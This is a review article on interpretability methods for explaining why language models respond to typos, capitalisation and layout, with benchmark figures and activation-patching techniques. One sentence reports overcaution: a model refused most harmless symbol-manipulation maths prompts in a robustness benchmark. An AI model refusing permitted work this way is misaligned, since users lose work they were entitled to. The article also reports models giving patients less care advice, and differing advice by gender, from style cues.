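# Interpretability methods for explaining language model sensitivity to surface features of prompts

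## What would count as explaining a model's sensitivity to surface wording?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a prompt by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picking one and appending it. The result depends on the request in the prompt, but also on surface features such as capitalization, spelling, punctuation, emoji and formality, which can vary without changing the request. Most research on this sensitivity measures how accuracy changes when the wording changes. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) points out that researchers know much less about how such changes affect a model's internal representations. Interpretability research examines the numbers a model computes between prompt and answer, and tries to find out which of them produce the answer.

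Suppose a model answers "Can you explain how compound interest works on a savings account?" with a formula and a worked table, but answers "can you explain how compund intrest works on a savings acount" with a story about a piggy bank. The misspellings may have garbled the request, so the model fell back on something vague and simple. Or the model may have understood both versions equally well and taken the careless typing as a sign that the writer was a child, or an adult with little schooling. Both accounts fit the two answers, so explaining the difference requires identifying what happened in the model between the request and the answer.

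### From characters to an answer

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 100,000 entries for GPT-4). Where the cuts fall depends on case and on neighbouring characters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into str, aw and berry, and "Strawberry" into Str, aw and berry, while the version in capitals splits into odder pieces such as RAW and ERRY. The paper's variants of this one word use 22 distinct tokens. The vocabulary doesn't mark str and Str as related, so the model has to learn that from its training text. Typos have a similar effect. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that one wrong character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar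 fragments, and that tokenizers which keep words whole are more vulnerable to this than those which already work in small pieces.

The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: a head compares the current position with the earlier ones, turns the quality of each match into a weight, and brings over a weighted mix of what it finds there. The other component, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately, running its vector through thousands of simple units called neurons. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the residual stream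 h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

so that the last vector in the stack equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have written on top of it. This additive structure makes the method described below possible, because an experimenter can take two prompts and ask which of the added pieces differ. The word "activation" covers any vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position.

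At the final position the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix and obtains a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, from which the model draws the next token:

P(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(logit j)

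Only the differences between logits affect token probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

### Two explanations and what they predict

According to the processing explanation, a surface feature changes the answer by changing how the model splits the text, attends to it or understands it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an earlier source of this idea, McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text has had less experience with improbable strings and so may handle them less reliably, even when the task is mechanical. When GPT-4 was asked to encode sentences in a simple letter-shifting cipher, it succeeded on 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones. They also predicted, and found, that the probability of the input matters less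 than the probability of the correct output, so a bad answer to an unusually spelled prompt isn't necessarily caused by the spelling. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) focuses on tokenization, arguing that when a tokenizer breaks natural words into several pieces, the small distortions can add up to a measurable change in output. In one of its examples, replacing "bury" with "hide" corrected the model's prediction, but the synonym also changes the meaning slightly, so tokenization may not be the only cause.

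The inference explanation holds that a surface feature changes the answer because the model treats it as evidence of a hidden user attribute, a trait such as age, gender, education or native language that the user has not stated. Training might produce this because people of different ages and backgrounds write differently, so guessing who is writing helps to predict what comes next. Models can connect style with age when asked to. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to match short texts to their real authors, and most of them confidently chose the wrong answer on the item where the young writer had used a formal register. This result doesn't show whether a model makes the same connection without being asked, for example while explaining compound interest.

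The two accounts make different predictions about activations. If the processing explanation is right, the problem should start at the damaged tokens, and the model's representation of the request should be weaker or different. Repairing that representation should repair the answer. A misspelling such as "intrest" should also do about as much harm as any other that disrupts the tokens equally, whatever it suggests about the writer.

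If the inference explanation is right, the typos change the model's representation of the user's attributes (its user model), which influences the answer, but not its representation of the request. Cues that share no tokens, such as missing capitals, slang and the plain statement "I'm in seventh grade", should shift the user model in the same direction. Holding the user model fixed while leaving the misspellings in the prompt should bring back the formula and the table.

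Both explanations can be true of one prompt. Lowercase text produces different tokens and also looks casual, and each of these may cause part of the change in an answer. A model's internals can also change without a consistent effect on the answer. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, studied 13 models and found that capitalising a phrase in lowercase text drew attention weight towards it in every text model they tested that lacked a separate reasoning phase, but accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A difference in processing therefore supports the processing explanation only if researchers can connect it to the difference in the answer.

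### Showing that there is an effect to explain

The two savings requests differ in a capital letter, a question mark and three spellings, so comparing them can't show which of these is responsible. Researchers instead use pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one feature, called minimal pairs. *What gives you away*, a LessWrong post on how models form impressions of their users, starts with 48 neutral messages on topics like travel and cooking and changes one feature of each at a time, producing 520 pairs.

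Even with a minimal pair, comparing a single answer to each prompt proves very little, because the model samples its tokens at random and the same prompt sent twice will often produce two different texts. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use a statistical test instead. They draw a batch of answers to each prompt and score how similar pairs of answers are in meaning, both within the original prompt's batch and across the two batches. If the edit has no effect, the two sets of scores should look alike. To estimate how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce, they pool all the answers, split them at random into two new batches, recompute the discrepancy, and repeat many times. If 9 of 999 reshuffles give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9) / (1 + 999), or 0.01. The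 test can detect only differences that the similarity score measures, so if the score ignores tone, the test may miss a model becoming condescending without changing its advice.

A small p-value shows that the edit shifted the answers, but not that the misspelling itself was responsible, because almost any change to a prompt may nudge the output somewhat. Testing this requires a control edit of similar size. If dropping a letter from "interest" moves the answers no further than a neutral one-word change does, the typo has no special effect. *What gives you away* uses random edits as its baseline for this reason. A well-chosen control can also help separate the two explanations. A scanning error that replaces the letter O with a zero breaks up a word much as a typo does, but it is evidence of a bad scan and only weak evidence about anyone's schooling. If such errors changed the answers just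 as typos do, the inference explanation would be somewhat less plausible.

### Activation patching

Once a minimal pair shows a dependable effect, the next job is to find where in the network the difference travels. The standard tool is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

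1. Run the model on the clean prompt (here, the one in standard spelling) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt (the same request with "intrest") and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the residual stream at the last token position after layer 14, overwrite the activation with the saved one from the clean run. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and record the output.

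The experimenter repeats the third run for every layer and position of interest. The usual score, which *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) writes out in this form for a study of letter counting, is the share of the effect that the patch restores:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the measure is the logit of "Compound", the first word of a textbook definition, minus the logit of "Imagine", the first word of the piggy-bank story. The measure is +3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run, and +2 with the patch after layer 14. The share restored is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4, so three quarters of the typo's effect on that first word passes through the patched vector.

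Some patching results are true by construction. If the prompts differ in a single token, overwriting that token's vector before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so it fully restores the clean output. Patching the last position at the same stage has no effect, because the two prompts are still identical there. The informative results show the layer at which the effect moves from the misspelled word to the position that produces the answer, and which components carry it.

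The score also depends on the choice of measure. If "Compound" and "Imagine" were the only options, the three gaps above would give "Compound" probabilities of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88, and the same patch would score about 90% instead of 75%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences for this kind of exploration because components add to logits more or less directly, while the same change in logits can move a probability a lot or a little depending on where it started. But logit differences can mislead too. A patch that merely damages the model, so that it favours neither word, moves the gap from −1 to 0 and scores 25% despite restoring nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the individual logits as well. Barez and colleagues add that the formula is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, since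 it then divides by a number close to zero, and that scores can exceed 1 or drop below 0. Both warnings apply to surface features, whose effect on any single token may be small.

Misspellings also complicate patching because they can change the number of tokens. Patching is simplest when both prompts have the same number, and Zhang and Nanda build their pairs that way. If "interest" is one token and "intrest" is two, every later word shifts by one position. An experimenter can use only edits that preserve the token count, or patch only at token positions the two prompts share, as *What gives you away* does.

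Experimenters can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the original behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary for it. Suppose garbled processing and a low estimate of the writer's education are each enough to produce the piggy bank. Repairing only one then changes nothing, because the other still produces it, and an experimenter who only makes repairs would conclude that neither matters. Introducing either fault into the clean run would reveal its effect.

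### Three grades of evidence

Claims about what goes on inside a model rest on evidence of very different strength, and three grades are worth keeping apart.

The weakest claim is that a property can be read from the activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict the property, for instance whether a message comes from a teenager. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes probe results as evidence of association. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that layer, but not whether anything later in the network uses it.

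In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that most of what a truthfulness probe relied on in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had little to do with the model's answers. They broke the probe down into sparse features, which are directions in activation space that are each active on few inputs. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The difference was smaller on held-out data, at 12% against 8.5%, and the experiment concerns truth rather than users.

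A stronger grade of explanation locates the effect by showing that patching a particular layer and position carries the difference from one run into the other. This is evidence from intervention, but it is coarse. A whole residual-stream vector holds the spelling, the topic, the tone and any estimate of the writer together, so a patch that restores the formula and the table shows where the difference passes but not what information it contains. It also matters which effect the experimenter has located. *What gives you away* uses patching to track a probe's reading of the user, so it traces how the model's impression of the user forms. Tracing how that impression affects the answer requires a separate experiment.

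An explanation reaches the strongest grade when changing the property itself, without changing the prompt, changes the answer. One way to do this is steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run. For example, the vector might raise the model's estimate of the writer's education while "intrest" stays in the prompt. If the answer then gives the formula again, the inference explanation has passed a test it could have failed. If the answer still uses the piggy bank, the result supports the processing explanation, though less decisively, since the vector may have captured only part of the estimate.

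Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention supports a claim about the prompts tested, but does not show that the mechanism found is the only one. They are more sceptical of counterfactual claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out. A user's complaint that the model talked down to her because she misspelled "interest" is roughly this kind of claim, and averages over hundreds of other prompts do not prove it. Researchers also usually explain only part of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that the components an analysis identifies typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

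## How much do misspellings, capitals and informal wording change the answers?

Changing only the layout of a prompt has moved models' test scores by more than 70 percentage points in the worst cases, though by less than 5 on average in two large models tested in 2025. Misspellings usually lower scores by a few points, and it isn't clear that newer models are less affected. Most of these figures come from benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers. Researchers write each question in several equivalent ways and compare the share that the model gets right. Accuracy is easy to measure, but it doesn't change when a model switches from explaining with a formula to explaining with a piggy bank, if both explanations are correct. Studies of medical advice come closer to measuring that kind of change.

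### Searching through equivalent layouts

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread that looks for the best and worst layouts of a prompt. It treats a layout as a series of labelled fields, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", and varies the case of the labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the style of any numbering. The question itself stays the same. The measure of sensitivity is the spread:

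spread = accuracy with the best layout − accuracy with the worst layout

Testing hundreds of layouts on every question is expensive, so FormatSpread treats the search like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. For each layout it keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy that the layout would achieve. After S correct answers out of N attempts, this distribution is

Beta(α + S, β + N − S)

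where α and β encode the initial guess. The tool draws one random value from each layout's distribution, tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, updates that distribution and repeats. This procedure, known as Thompson sampling, wastes few questions on layouts that already look mediocre, while a layout with few results still gets its chance because its draws vary widely. Half the budget goes to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst. With 320 layouts and 51,200 evaluations, the estimated spread came within 1 point of the true one, while dividing the questions evenly among the layouts came within 4.

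Across 53 classification tasks, with ten layouts for each, the median spread between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. The search through 320 layouts found a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, a large open model from 2023. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 and the maximum was 56.2. Adding layouts to a search can widen the spread but never narrow it, so spreads from searches of different sizes aren't comparable.

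Capital letters had no consistent effect. In one task, changing the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lowercase raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. In another, putting "Passage" and "Answer" into capitals raised it from 37.2% to 44.1%. The choice of case alone almost never predicted accuracy. Dillitzer and colleagues found similarly mixed effects when they capitalised phrases inside the text. Sclar and colleagues also made two small layout changes in a row, and accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as often as expected by chance. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another.

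### Scatter and shift

An edit to a prompt can change many answers while barely changing overall accuracy. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to answer 11,000 classification questions, having it pick the most probable token at each step to avoid random sampling. Adding a space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 answers. Accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.5% with the space at the beginning and to 78.4% with it at the end.

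If all 500 changes had turned right answers into wrong ones, accuracy would have fallen by about 4.5 points. If each change had been equally likely to gain or lose a right answer, the typical net change would be √500, or about 22 answers (0.2 points). The observed change is no larger than that, so the extra space caused scatter, in which individual answers change without any overall direction. A shift is a change in a consistent direction, such as misspelled questions about savings receiving simpler explanations.

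Informal wording made little difference in these tasks. GPT-3.5 scored 78.0% whether the prompt began with "Hello.", "Hello!" or "Howdy!", or ended with "Thank you." Larger versions of Llama 2 changed fewer answers than smaller ones in response to such edits. Asking for the answer in a particular data format lowered accuracy more. GPT-3.5 scored 79.6% with no specified format, 74.4% with XML and 73.2% with CSV. However, a required output format is part of the request, so it isn't strictly a surface feature.

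Some measures of sensitivity combine scatter and shift. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the variation in these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Variance between questions reflects some questions being harder than others, and variance within a question reflects the model answering it correctly in some wordings but not in others. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly, and answers each of the others correctly in half of its wordings. Its overall accuracy is 75% and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance within a question is 0 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, or 0.125 on average, so wording accounts for two thirds of the total. But the original wordings might also score 75%, in which case the edits have not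 lowered accuracy.

By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They ran each prompt only once, so the figures include any randomness that would have appeared even with the same wording. They therefore treat the figures as upper bounds.

### How much comes from the scoring

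A model may answer correctly in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions, and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the answer options or searched the output for an exact match. For the alternative, they gave a second language model the question, the correct answer and the response, and asked it whether the response matched.

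For Gemma-2-9B on a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 versions was 28 points under conventional scoring and 0.5 points with the judge model. The judge model also made the ranking of the four open models much more consistent. Conventional scoring can work well if it recognises equivalent answers. On mathematics problems, a program that simplified expressions before comparing them gave results about as stable as the judge's.

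Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, also found that scoring matters, but in their tests exact matching was the unstable method. Across 52 tasks, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points between layouts when the model wrote out its answer and a program looked for an exact match. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points when they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, a method close to the one Hua and colleagues found so unstable. The two studies used different tasks and edits, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they show that neither conventional method is always more stable.

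A judge model may itself be sensitive to wording, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this before using one as a replacement. In a very small test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini two equivalent instructions for choosing the better of a pair of responses. GPT-4o-mini made the same choice under both instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7. The judges in *Flaw or Artifact?* had an easier task because they could see the correct answer. Replacing one judge with another barely changed the results, and human annotators largely agreed with the judges.

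Even with the better scoring from human annotators, 27% of the questions received at least one right and one wrong answer across their 12 versions. On a set of very hard science questions, the proportion was 48%. Average accuracy was stable even though many individual answers changed between versions. The 12 versions were clean paraphrases and reformatted instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that better scoring would remove the effect of typos.

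### Have newer models become less sensitive?

Larger models are considerably less sensitive to layout. On ten tasks with ten layouts each, Seleznyov and colleagues found average spreads of 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, against 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. Individual tasks could still produce spreads of 8 to 10 points in the two larger models. Taking a majority vote over several layouts reduced the larger models' average spreads to 2.8 and 1.8. Training small models on varied layouts raised accuracy but significantly reduced the spread in only one of eight.

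Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, report much larger effects from the character that separates solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B was no more robust than the 8B version. GPT-4o had the largest gap, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?".

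That last figure depends heavily on the poor result for one character, the question mark. GPT-4o's mean accuracy was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A question mark between examples may obscure where one ends and the next begins. Naming the separator in the instructions raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points, which fits this explanation. This result reveals a real weakness, but ordinary users rarely write prompts this way.

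The picture is less favourable for misspellings and other damage to words. Romanou and colleagues applied several kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest loss within each group of edits. Some of the averages, in accuracy points, were:

| Model | Damage to words | Extra characters around the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 |
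| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 |

The two commercial models lost far less than the open models when stray quotation marks and line breaks were added, but about as much when the words themselves changed. The middle column shows the most harmful edit of its kind, from candidates that included typos, deleting small words, and splitting or merging words. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by roughly 2 points.

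Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested heavier misspelling by altering one word in ten, either replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters. They averaged accuracy over four reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o lost 8.0 points to keyboard errors and 6.0 to swaps. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, lost 9.3 and 5.0 with its reasoning phase switched off, so it was not clearly better than GPT-4o at handling misspellings. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters lost between 11 and 17 points.

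Some of this loss may come from typos that change the problem itself, rather than from sensitivity to spelling. Damaged numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and a person would also get the wrong answer if "48 apples" became "58 apples".

Extra reasoning doesn't reliably reduce these losses. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard errors and 8.7 to swaps, both larger losses than without it. These runs used only 100 questions each, so the exact difference is uncertain. Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 for step-by-step reasoning reduced its average loss slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

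*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems with much stranger alterations, such as text arranged in a winding path. It reports average accuracy losses of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's loss was mainly due to its refusing most of the prompts that required manipulating symbols. The benchmark counts both refusals and misunderstandings as wrong answers, although they have different causes.

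*LANTERN* (2026) found that smaller models' robustness to noisy text depended on the particular model and the benchmark, not on size alone. On one set of reasoning problems, Phi-4's performance fell by 9.79%, while that of a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters improved slightly. Earlier work reviewed in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) found that training a model to follow instructions raises its average score, but most of its sensitivity remains.

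More generally, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues examined 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance went with lower variance. Part of this link is arithmetic, because the variance of a right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. It falls from 0.24 at 60% accuracy to about 0.05 at 95%. A strong model may look stable on an easy benchmark because it has few uncertain answers that could change.

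Models have therefore become less sensitive to layout, at least outside unusual cases such as a question mark between examples. The evidence that they have become less sensitive to misspellings is weak, though all of it concerns models that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Messages that suggest a kind of person

Unlike most benchmark questions, a patient's message gives a model a reason to treat one writer differently from another. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited such messages to resemble those of particular groups. They added typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience with technology, uncertain wording to represent people with health anxiety, and "colourful" wording to represent people with a dramatic manner. They also changed or removed the patient's gender.

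The researchers took messages from questions attached to summaries of cancer patients' records and from posts on a Reddit medical forum, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a smaller medical model answered each version at least three times. The researchers extracted three recommendations from every answer: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. They compared these with the recommendations given for the unedited messages and with doctors' judgements.

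For the question of managing at home, the results separate changed answers from changes towards less care. All figures are percentage-point differences from the unedited messages, averaged over the models and both sources:

| Edit | Changed answers | Reduced care |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Swapped gender | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 |
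| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Colourful wording clearly shifted answers towards telling patients to look after themselves. Typos changed about as many answers as exclamation marks did, but the changes mostly cancelled out, and the net shift of 1.0 point towards less care was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On another question, typos reduced recommendations to visit a clinic by 1.9 points, a small but statistically significant effect.

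The distinction affects how to read the study's best-known number, the 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage that MIT News describes in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. That range appears to match the column of changed answers. The increase in advice to seek less care was smaller for every edit in the table.

Some of the changes also harmed one group more than another. When the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. According to MIT News, models were also more likely to tell women to manage at home, even when the messages contained no explicit gender cues.

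The effects of the tone edits are harder to attribute to surface wording than those of the typos. A Llama model rewrote the messages to make them colourful or uncertain, whereas simple text-processing rules inserted the typos and spaces. Colourful rewriting lengthened the average cancer message from 115 to 132 words. The tone edits may also have changed what a careful reader would conclude, because a patient who is unsure whether she has chest pain has given the doctor different information from one who is certain.

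*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations for patient cases more than clinicians did in response to changes in gender and style. MIT News reports follow-up work in which the edits from the original study did not affect clinicians' accuracy, which makes it less likely that those edits removed medically important facts.

Dialect can suggest a kind of person even when nothing is misspelled. Sociolinguists study reactions to dialect with matched guises, presenting the same content in two dialects and asking listeners or readers to describe the speaker. A language model can replace the human judge. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier research in which models associated African American English with racial stereotypes. As with the test on the seventeen-year-old's writing, an association a model makes when asked about the writer may not affect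 its ordinary advice.

### Why the answers cannot decide between the explanations

Both explanations can account for why colourful wording led the model to recommend less care. On the processing explanation, the extra words and exclamations reduced the weight the model gave to the symptoms, so it represented the case as milder. On the inference explanation, the model represented the symptoms accurately but inferred that the writer exaggerates.

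Garbled text can shift answers in a consistent direction, rather than only adding random errors, if the model has a default answer. For example, if it tends to recommend rest at home whenever it misses a serious symptom, any edit that obscures symptoms will reduce the care it recommends. A consistent direction therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is inferring something about the writer. The 3.6-point effect of extra spaces could come from such a default, because stray spaces, like scanning errors, are only weak evidence about the writer.

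A model may still be inferring something about the writer even when misspellings don't shift its answers in a consistent direction. It might take misspellings in one message as a sign of a child and in another as a sign of a doctor typing in a hurry. It could then simplify the first answer and make the second more technical, and the average would show neither change.

Zhu and colleagues inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which make a prompt sound casual but leave its words intact. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% with clean text, 84.0% with fillers and 70.6% with keyboard errors. For arithmetic, this favours the processing explanation, because damaged words lowered accuracy while a casual manner barely changed it. It is weak evidence about advice or teaching, because the right answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on who is asking.

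An experimenter could also leave the typos in a medical message and add "I'm a nurse". If the answer became as detailed as the one to the clean message, that would fit the inference explanation, since the statement would have corrected a false impression of the writer. But the word "nurse" might prompt technical detail even if the model had never formed an impression from the typos, so this result wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

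## What happens inside a model when it reads misspelled or oddly capitalised words?

A language model can often recover a word from broken pieces in the first half of its layers, and blocking this recovery lowers its accuracy. This supports one part of the processing explanation, regardless of what the model infers about the writer. Capital letters change how a model distributes its attention, but Dillitzer and colleagues capitalised the correct answers to their test questions, so the changes in accuracy they found may not reflect how well the models read the text.

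### How a word breaks

The tokenizer introduces the first difference. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is a single token, and "youneg", which is split into "you" and "neg". Neither piece is related to age, so the model has to infer "young" from the context.

How far capitals break up a word depends on the tokenizer, as the versions of "running" listed by Dillitzer and colleagues show:

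| Written form | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | running | running | running |
| RUNNING | RUN + NING | RUNNING | R + UN + NING |
| RuNnInG | Ru + N + n + In + G | Ru + N + n + In + G | Ru + N + n + In + G |

Writing whole prompts in capitals increased their token count by 7.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B, while lowercase changed it by less than 0.1%.

An error that looks bad to a person may barely change the tokens. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied typos in Korean, whose letters combine into syllable blocks. A typo can turn one block into another valid block or leave letters that don't form a block. The researchers added such errors to 5% to 25% of the syllables in 35,030 exam questions, leaving the answer options intact. Accuracy fell steadily as errors increased, by up to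 10.0 points for EXAONE 7.8B, a Korean-English model, and 7.0 for Qwen3-4B. Deleting up to a quarter of the spaces between words hardly lowered accuracy, although Korean readers find missing spaces disruptive. Lee and Lee suggest that the tokenizers partly recover the word boundaries.

Missing spaces look at least as careless as a wrong letter, so the loss on these questions followed the damage to the words rather than the impression the text gives of its writer. This is what the processing explanation predicts.

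### Putting the pieces back together

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Tokens to Words* how a model rebuilds a word from its pieces. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and split them, for instance "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they compared the residual stream at the last piece with the input vector of every entry in the vocabulary. If the closest entry was "cats", they counted the word as recovered. The recovery rate began to rise after the fourth layer and peaked at over 80% around layer 15 of 32.

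They then introduced typos by swapping two letters, deleting one or inserting one. Recovery peaked at about 40%. Counting a word as recovered if it appeared at any layer raised the figures to 93% for artificial splits and 66% for typos. Unlike an artificial split, a typo also corrupts some of the evidence about which word the writer meant. The measure is strict, since an activation closer to "cat" than to "cats" counts as a failure when the intended word is "cats", so the model may understand more misspelled words than these figures suggest.

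Recovery happens in two stages. In the first two or three layers, attention heads bring information from the earlier pieces to the last one. In these layers, the second token of a two-token word attends to the first more than a whole word attends to the token before it, but in later layers it attends less. MLPs then add a vector that resembles the complete word. To test the second stage, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and cancelled the MLP outputs that carried the full word. These outputs appeared in about 5% of layers. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while cancelling the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

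A further experiment tested whether the model used the rebuilt word to answer a question. The model named the capital of a country correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was intact, and 88% when it was split in two. Cancelling random MLP outputs lowered accuracy on the split names to 74%, while cancelling the outputs that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%. The answer therefore depended on the rebuilt word, at least for names that were split but correctly spelled.

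Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, took fragmentation to its limit by giving models their prompts one character at a time. At each layer and character position they listed the five vocabulary entries that best matched the activation. Their recovery score for a layer is

recovery = distinct original tokens that appear in any of these lists / all distinct original tokens

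The results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, were:

| Model | Normal accuracy (%) | Change with single characters (points) | Highest recovery score (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8 | −3.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6 | −2.3 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | −35.8 | 69.9 |

Qwen lost the least accuracy despite having the lowest recovery score, so the score can't explain the differences between model families. Within a family, the larger models recovered more words in their early layers and lost less accuracy. Qwen 2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion.

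To find out whether models used the recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. At the characters that made up a word, they subtracted the part of the activation h that pointed in the word's direction w:

h ← h − (h · w) w

(This removes exactly that part if w has length 1.) Accuracy fell substantially when they began the removal in an early layer but hardly changed when they began later, apparently because the model had already used the words by then. In Llama 3.2 3B, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing them caused most of the drop in accuracy. Stopping the characters of a word from attending to each other also lowered accuracy, again mainly in early layers. Doing so in the first five layers reduced recovery of the words.

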